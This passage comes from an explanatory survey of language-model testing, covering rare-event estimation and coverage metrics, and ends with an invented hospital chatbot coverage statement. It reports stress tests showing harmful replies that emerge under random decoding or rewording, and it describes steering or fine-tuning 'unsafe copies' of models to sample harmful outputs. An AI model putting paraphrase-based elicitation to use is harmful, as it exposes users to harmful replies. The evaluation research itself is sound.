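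$$\frac{200}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{50{,}000} = 4 \times 10^{-6}.$$

The estimate is right on average over many repetitions, but any single estimate depends on finding the inputs that cause failures. A tester who doesn't know that a second word also causes failures will almost always miss its contribution. Wu and Hilton's methods use derivatives to find tokens that make the target output more likely. One treats each position separately, while the other takes a random walk through whole inputs. The random walk did better on the larger models, where combinations of tokens seem to matter more.

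Alternatively, activation extrapolation can estimate how likely a model is to output a target token without finding any input that produces it. The most successful version records the model's final internal vector for each input in a random sample and splits each vector into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then combines every first part with every second part. With 65,000 inputs, this gives over 4 billion artificial vectors, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token. This can reveal an output that requires two unusual conditions at once, even if the sample contains each condition only separately. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts aren't necessarily independent.

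Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still want better extrapolation methods, because the probability of some events is easy to estimate even when an input that causes them is nearly impossible to find. For example, if a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random would give that output's probability.

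The comparison made all the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* used the same benchmark in 2026 without that adjustment. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest events, and the extrapolation method's estimates were too high, especially for those events. A new method that applied multilevel splitting to the internal vectors gave less biased but more scattered estimates. The top-ranked method depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized. A tester who is mainly worried about underestimating a risk might reasonably prefer the extrapolation method, since it tends to overestimate.

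These results do not yet apply to a chatbot in ordinary use, because the inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens and the output was a single token, decoded without randomness.

### Rare replies to one prompt

Other recent work keeps the prompt fixed and estimates how often random decoding produces a bad reply. Angell and colleagues sent five small models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Without random decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests.

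To avoid so much sampling, they make an unsafe copy of the model by adding to its internal activations a vector that makes harmful replies more likely. They sample from the copy and weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Direct estimation would need 10 to 20 times as many samples. The method requires access to the model's weights and uses a language model to judge which replies are harmful.

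Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the probabilities of even rarer events by changing the weights of the copy. A bad reply can come about in many ways. If training teaches the copy only the easiest of them, the others rarely appear in the sample but count very heavily when they do, which makes the estimate unstable. Yang and colleagues therefore penalise the copy for moving too far from the original. They tested over 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For the rarest events in the simplest setting, whether certain tokens appear in the output, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the computation used for training. In the smaller model, 95% of these estimates were off by no more than a factor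 of about 16.

The method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) needs no second model. It makes small random changes to a reply and keeps those that suit a chosen score. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000, because small changes rarely lead from ordinary text to an isolated group of unusual replies.

A probability that is accurate for one prompt may be badly wrong for a paraphrase of it. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about one in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst paraphrase. These are the extremes of 26 wordings, but randomness in decoding can't explain a gap that large.

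Angell and colleagues then used the estimates for 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to forecast the highest risks among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. But the second set was only a little over twice as large as the first, and the researchers appear to have split the paraphrases at random without keeping those of the same request together. With 25 paraphrases per request, nearly every request would then have appeared in both sets. The result supports forecasts about new wordings of requests that the tester has already tried, but it is much weaker evidence about new requests.

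## What can a coverage figure mean for open-ended text?

A bound on the failure rate applies to a particular distribution of prompts. Many readers of a test report would rather know how much of the range of possible inputs the tests included. Software engineers answer that question with coverage, the share of a defined, countable set of test targets that a test suite has exercised. The denominator is the total number of targets, and open-ended text has no obvious total.

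### Coverage in ordinary software

A short program that calculates a dose in milligrams from a child's weight in kilograms has an obvious denominator:

```python
def dose(weight):
    if weight < 3:
        return "ask a doctor"
    mg = 12.5 * weight
    if mg > 1000:
        mg = 1000
    return mg
```

The body of the function has six statements. It has four branches, because each "if" can be true or false. Tests with weights of 2 kg and 100 kg run all six statements, so statement coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is 75%, because neither test reaches the second "if" with a dose of 1,000 mg or less, which is the ordinary case. A third test at 20 kg raises branch coverage to 100%.

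A low figure is useful because it points to code that no test has run. A high figure is weaker evidence. If the programmer had typed 15 instead of 12.5, the three tests would still run every statement, and the tester would find the mistake only by checking the doses. If the programmer forgot that some nurses enter weights in pounds, the figure would not reveal the omission, because coverage counts only code that exists.

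Larger test suites tend to have higher coverage and find more failures because they contain more tests. To learn whether coverage itself helps find failures, researchers have to compare suites of the same size.

### A percentage of all prompts

A billion different tests would cover $10^{-91}$ of the $10^{100}$ possible 20-token prompts, and a trillion would cover $10^{-88}$. Both round to 0%, so the figure is effectively the same for a careful test suite and a careless one. Excluding gibberish doesn't help much, because nobody can count the sensible prompts and there are still far too many to test.

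The percentage of possible prompts tested would also be a poor measure of how thorough the testing was. A random sample can give a useful bound on the failure rate even if it contains almost none of the population it came from, and a suite could contain a trillion prompts that nobody will ever type. Testers therefore count things such as topics, written requirements, parts of the model or combinations of prompt features. Each of these gives a finite list, but 100% coverage means only that the tests reached every item on it.

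### Pairs of prompt features

Suppose a tester describes dose questions by ten factors, such as writing style, spelling, units of weight and irrelevant detail. Each factor has four values. For writing style, they might be full sentences, terse notes, dictation and slang. The numbers of complete combinations and of pairs of values are

$$4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \binom{10}{2} \times 4^2 = 45 \times 16 = 720.$$

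Each test contains 45 pairs of values, one for each pair of factors, so a small suite can include every possible pair of values. Engineers call such a suite a covering array. A 2-way array contains every pair of values at least once, and a 3-way array contains every triple. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the proportion of valid combinations of a given size that appear in a set of tests. Only valid combinations count because some are impossible, such as a newborn who weighs 60 kg.

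For the ten factors, 28 tests are enough. The first 16 come from a standard table of 16 rows and five columns, filled with the values 1 to 4 so that any two columns contain all 16 pairs. The tester uses the five columns for factors 1 to 5 and copies them for factors 6 to 10. The only pairs still missing are the unequal values of a factor and its own copy, such as factors 1 and 6. Twelve more tests supply these pairs. In each of them, factors 1 to 5 all take one value and factors 6 to 10 all take a different one, which gives $4 \times 3 = 12$ combinations.

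The tester can now report 100% coverage of pairs. By comparison, 28 tests with randomly chosen values would cover about 84% of the pairs on average.

Suppose, however, that the chatbot gives a wrong dose only when a note is dictated, has the weight in pounds and mentions the child's brother. There are $120 \times 64 = 7{,}680$ triples of values, and each test contains 120 of them, so 28 tests can cover at most 3,360, or 44%. The tester's 28 tests might miss the triple that causes the error. A suite of 28 random tests would have a 36% chance of including it. Covering every triple would take at least 64 tests.

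The figure also does not account for factors that nobody listed. If every test is in English, even running all 1,048,576 combinations would not reveal that the chatbot fails in Polish. A listed value such as "several typing errors" describes an enormous number of texts, and the tester tries only a few of them. If a pair of values causes a failure in one run out of five, a single test of that pair will usually pass.

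*M$^3$-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, shows how the choice of factors determines what full pairwise coverage guarantees. Suppose a tester has 20 altered versions of an image and 20 of a question. If she treats the image and the question as two factors, covering all pairs takes all 400 combinations. If she instead describes each version by its type of change (one of five) and its severity (one of four levels), she has four factors, and 25 tests cover all pairs. Both suites have 100% pairwise coverage, but the smaller one leaves out 375 of the 400 combinations.

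The case for pairwise testing comes mainly from ordinary software. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) reports that most software failures involve only a few parameters. *TestifAI* (2026), on testing deep learning systems, describes this as an assumption of the method. It may be a poor assumption for language models, since the earlier study of interactions within prompts found that interactions involving many parts of the input were the most sensitive to changes. *M$^3$-Test* judges a suite by both coverage and the failures it exposes on requests that the model handled correctly before the change. The reason it gives is that neuron coverage, a different measure, can rise without helping a suite find defects.

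### Topics, risks and regions of embedding space

Many test reports count topics or risks instead. A tester who lists ten topics and asks one question about each can claim 100% coverage. If she divides each topic into ten subtopics, the same ten questions cover only 10%. The number of tests per topic is more informative. If the model fails on a tenth of the questions about a topic, one question has a 10% chance of revealing a failure, while 30 independent questions have a 96% chance of revealing at least one.

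A list of topics is still useful for finding gaps, but it can't reveal risks that aren't on it. In the earlier hospital example, only ten of the 1,000 test questions came from dictation, and counting the questions by type would have shown this before testing began.

Testers can avoid writing a list by turning each prompt into a vector, dividing the vector space into regions and counting the regions that contain a test. They choose the number of regions, which becomes the denominator. With 1,000 tests, coverage could reach 100% of 100 regions but no more than 1% of 100,000. Splitting each number in a 768-number vector into "high" and "low" would make $2^{768}$ regions, or about $10^{231}$, which is even worse than counting prompts. Grouping logged prompts by similarity gives a manageable number of regions, but prompts unlike anything in the log have no region of their own. Questions about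 250 mg and 2,500 mg may also fall in the same region, so a test of one would count as covering the other.

### Neuron coverage

A model's internal units provide a denominator that doesn't depend on a list of topics. Neuron coverage treats each unit, or neuron, roughly as a software tester treats a statement. In its simplest form, a neuron counts as covered if its output $a_n(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one text $x$ in the test suite $T$:

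$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of neurons with } \max_{x \in T} a_n(x) > t}{\text{total number of neurons}}.$$

Other versions divide each neuron's range into intervals, look for outputs outside the range seen in training, or measure relationships between neurons.

Neuron coverage is only loosely analogous to code coverage. A program statement does a particular job, and a test can't find a fault in a statement it never runs. A neuron may contribute to many unrelated outputs, and a failure can come from an unusual combination of neurons even if earlier tests activated each one separately.

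In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested six coverage criteria, one of them in two versions, on three kinds of transformer. Encoder-only models such as BERT mainly classify text, decoder-only models such as Llama generate it token by token, and encoder-decoder models such as T5 turn one text into another. The researchers started with 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly, then added either 5,000 altered texts that left the model's answer unchanged or 5,000 that made it wrong. If coverage responds to failures, the second set should raise it more.

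Coverage rose for most criteria whether or not the added texts caused errors, but those that did added only about 0.3 percentage points more on average (0.32 in the paper's main finding, 0.28 in its detailed results). For the criterion that counts neurons whose output exceeds the highest value seen in training, harmless changes raised coverage in decoder-only models by 21.8 points and damaging changes raised it by 22.6. Most of the increase therefore came from adding unfamiliar text, whether or not the model failed on it.

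Some of the evidence is more favorable. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of 33 comparisons. With the strictest threshold for simple neuron coverage, damaging changes raised coverage in decoder-only models by 4.1 points, compared with 1.9 for harmless ones. But with the loosest threshold, BERT reached 100% coverage on the original texts, all of which it had classified correctly. Those texts exposed no failures, yet no additional test could raise coverage.

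Ren and colleagues made many of the damaging texts with programs such as TextFooler, whose substitutions sometimes change the right answer. Some of the "errors" may therefore have been reasonable responses.

Coverage worked better for identifying varied test suites. On classification tasks, Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with two suites built from altered copies of a small subset. The coverage criteria ranked the three suites in the expected order in 26 of 33 comparisons. They also correctly ranked suites by the number of text classes and examples in 30 of 33. A tester could use coverage to notice that 5,000 prompts are nearly all alike, though variety alone doesn't guarantee that a suite will find more failures.

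A more practical experiment used coverage to guide a search. A program altered 1,000 starting texts by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. When guided by coverage, it kept the altered texts that increased coverage and used them as new starting points. Each version of the search produced 10,000 texts for classification.

| Guidance | Texts that caused an error | Reported time |
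|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | Not given |
| Neurons above a threshold | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Neurons above or below their training range | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Neurons above their training range | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

Guiding with simple neuron coverage found 15 more errors than no guidance, which could easily be chance. Guiding with all three criteria together found 456 more than no guidance, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. Every version produced the same number of texts, so suite size can't explain this gain. The gain is the study's best evidence that coverage can help find failures.

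It is less clear whether the guidance is worth the computation. At its original success rate, the unguided search would need about 12,870 texts to find 2,045 errors, or 2,870 more than it tried. If the 265 seconds were all extra time, random alteration would be faster whenever it could produce and test more than about 11 texts per second. On translation and summarisation, the combined guidance took about 7,700 seconds, but it lowered output quality scores by 10.65%, compared with 7.11% for random changes.

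The models are all old and have at most 7 billion parameters. Neuron coverage also requires access to a model's internals, so a customer of a commercial chatbot can't measure it. Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text, which keeps the calculation manageable but can hide a strong response to one word. They recommend combining criteria and using them alongside other tests.

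### Coverage of written requirements

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) uses the requirements in a prompt as the denominator. When a language model has written a program from that prompt, the method measures the share of those requirements that the program's tests check. It doesn't measure how many different prompts a tester has tried.

One of their examples asks for a function that takes two whole numbers, $n$ and $m$. It has three requirements:

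- average the integers from $n$ through $m$
- round the answer to the nearest integer and convert it to binary
- return −1 if $n$ is greater than $m$

A faulty program might implement the first two requirements and ignore the third. Two ordinary tests would then run every statement in it, so statement coverage would be 100%. A test with $n = 7$ and $m = 5$ would expose the fault but wouldn't raise statement coverage, because the program has no code for the third requirement. Counting the requirements tested would show that the two ordinary tests had missed the third.

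To decide automatically which test checks which requirement, Tambon and colleagues use a language model's surprise. If the model gives a sequence of tokens a low probability, the sequence has a high cross-entropy. For a test $T$ with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and a set of requirements $\mathcal{R}$,

$$H(T \mid \mathcal{R}) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}, \mathcal{R}).$$

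They calculate this once with the ordinary prompt and again after making the model pay more attention to one requirement, $R_i$. They do this by raising the attention weights on its words wherever these receive less than a tenth of the total. The test covers the requirement if the entropy falls far enough:

$$H(T \mid \mathcal{R} \text{ with attention on } R_i) - H(T \mid \mathcal{R}) < \tau,$$

where the threshold $\tau$ is zero or negative. Prompt coverage is the share of requirements that at least one test covers.

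Entropy is unreliable for long tests, so Tambon and colleagues ask the model whether the test follows from the requirements and compute the entropy from the probability of a single token that means yes. Suppose this probability is 0.60 for the test with 7 and 5. Extra attention to the third requirement raises it to 0.80, so the entropy falls from 0.51 to 0.22, a change of −0.29. Extra attention to the first requirement lowers the probability to 0.55, so the entropy rises by 0.09. With a threshold of −0.05, the test covers only the third requirement.

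Tests can cover a requirement without checking every part of it. In the published example, the two ordinary tests average the integers from 1 to 5 and from 7 to 13. The averages are exactly 3 and 10, so neither needs rounding, yet both tests count as covering the requirement to round and convert. A program that always rounded down would pass all three tests, even though they reach 100% prompt coverage.

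Tambon and colleagues tested the method on Python problems from HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench, using two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma3. Higher prompt coverage was associated with better fault detection, even after they controlled for the number of tests. For suites of three tests on HumanEval+, going from no coverage to full coverage raised the estimated chance of finding a fault by 39 percentage points with Qwen and 15 with Gemma. On LiveCodeBench, the gains were 7 points with Qwen and 9 with Gemma. The gains shrank as the suites grew, since larger suites already found most faults.

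In another experiment, GPT-4.1-nano wrote extra tests for faulty programs. It received either the program with unexecuted lines marked or the description with uncovered requirements marked. A fault counted as detected if a new test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

| Problems | Faulty programs | Detected with code coverage | Detected with prompt coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
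| HumanEval+ | 88 | 16 (18.2%) | 43 (48.9%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 68 | 16 (23.5%) | 39 (57.4%) |

This is strong evidence that tests based on the description found more faults, but weaker evidence for the entropy criterion, because the experiment has no third group in which GPT-4.1-nano sees the description without marks. The model that saw the faulty code may also have copied the code's mistakes into the expected answers. On HumanEval+, its tests made 54 of the faulty programs behave differently from correct ones, but only 16 of these counted as detections. Across the two sets, code coverage also led to nine detections that prompt coverage missed.

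A hospital could adapt the idea to a chatbot by listing the requirements in the chatbot's instructions, such as asking for the child's weight if it is missing, and checking that every requirement has tests. Tambon and colleagues did not evaluate this use. Each requirement would apply to an unlimited range of conversations, so passing a test in one conversation would show little about the rest. The denominator would also omit requirements that the instructions leave out, which models often handle inconsistently.

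### Official wording on untested questions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes results on tested questions from estimates about similar ones. Its February 2026 announcement *New Report*, which summarises the publication NIST AI 800-3, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance across the "broader universe of questions similar to those in the benchmark". NIST asks evaluators to state which they mean and to disclose their assumptions.

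If a model always gives the same answers and gets 160 of a benchmark's 200 questions right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, but the estimate of its generalized accuracy has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. NIST notes that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

This margin is valid only if the questions are like random draws from the wider population. Benchmark writers seldom draw questions that way, and "similar" doesn't define a population precisely. A tester who claims generalized accuracy should therefore say which questions she considers similar and why hers represent them. NIST's definition does not support a claim about all possible prompts.

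A separate draft, NIST AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". Comments on the draft closed on 31 March 2026, and no final version appears to have been published by mid-November. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft's practice of reporting qualified claims. It also quotes a warning that the analysis "may not statistically account for factors such as prompt format". It recommends adding to the guidance that a single run doesn't establish reliable capability, and that evaluators should report how results change when they reword the input.

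Other recent guidance adds little on this point. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, excludes adversarial testing and the interpretation of results from its scope. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announces a draft method for designing assessments around an organisation's goals, but does not address coverage or untested inputs.

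### A model coverage statement

A tester can follow the distinction in NIST AI 800-3 by reporting each kind of evidence with its own denominator. The hospital chatbot and all the figures in the statement below are invented.

> DoseHelp 2.1 answers nurses' questions about doses of 40 drugs on the children's wards of one hospital. This statement covers single typed questions in English, with the instructions and settings in use on 1 September 2026. Testers drew 1,200 questions at random from the 46,000 that nurses sent between June and August 2026, and ran each once. Two pharmacists checked every reply against the hospital's dosing guide and found three wrong doses (0.25%). With 95% confidence, the failure rate for questions drawn from this log is below 0.65%. In a separate check, the pharmacists caught all 60 errors that a colleague had planted. Allowing for errors they might still miss raises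 the limit to 0.68%, with at least 90% confidence. Testers also wrote 28 versions of a dose question that together include all 720 pairs of values of ten listed features, such as spelling, style and units. They ran each version five times. Two versions, both with weights in pounds, led to a wrong dose at least once. The tests did not include every combination of values for three features. An automated search tried synonyms and typing errors on 50 logged questions, with 2,000 runs per question. A program compared each dose with the guide, and the pharmacists checked the apparent failures. The search found wrong doses for four questions, and all four failures recurred when testers ran the same wordings again. The search shows that such failures exist, but does not measure how often nurses will meet them. The tests exclude other languages, longer conversations, photographs, deliberate attempts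 to obtain harmful replies, drugs added after August 2026, and later versions of the model or its instructions.
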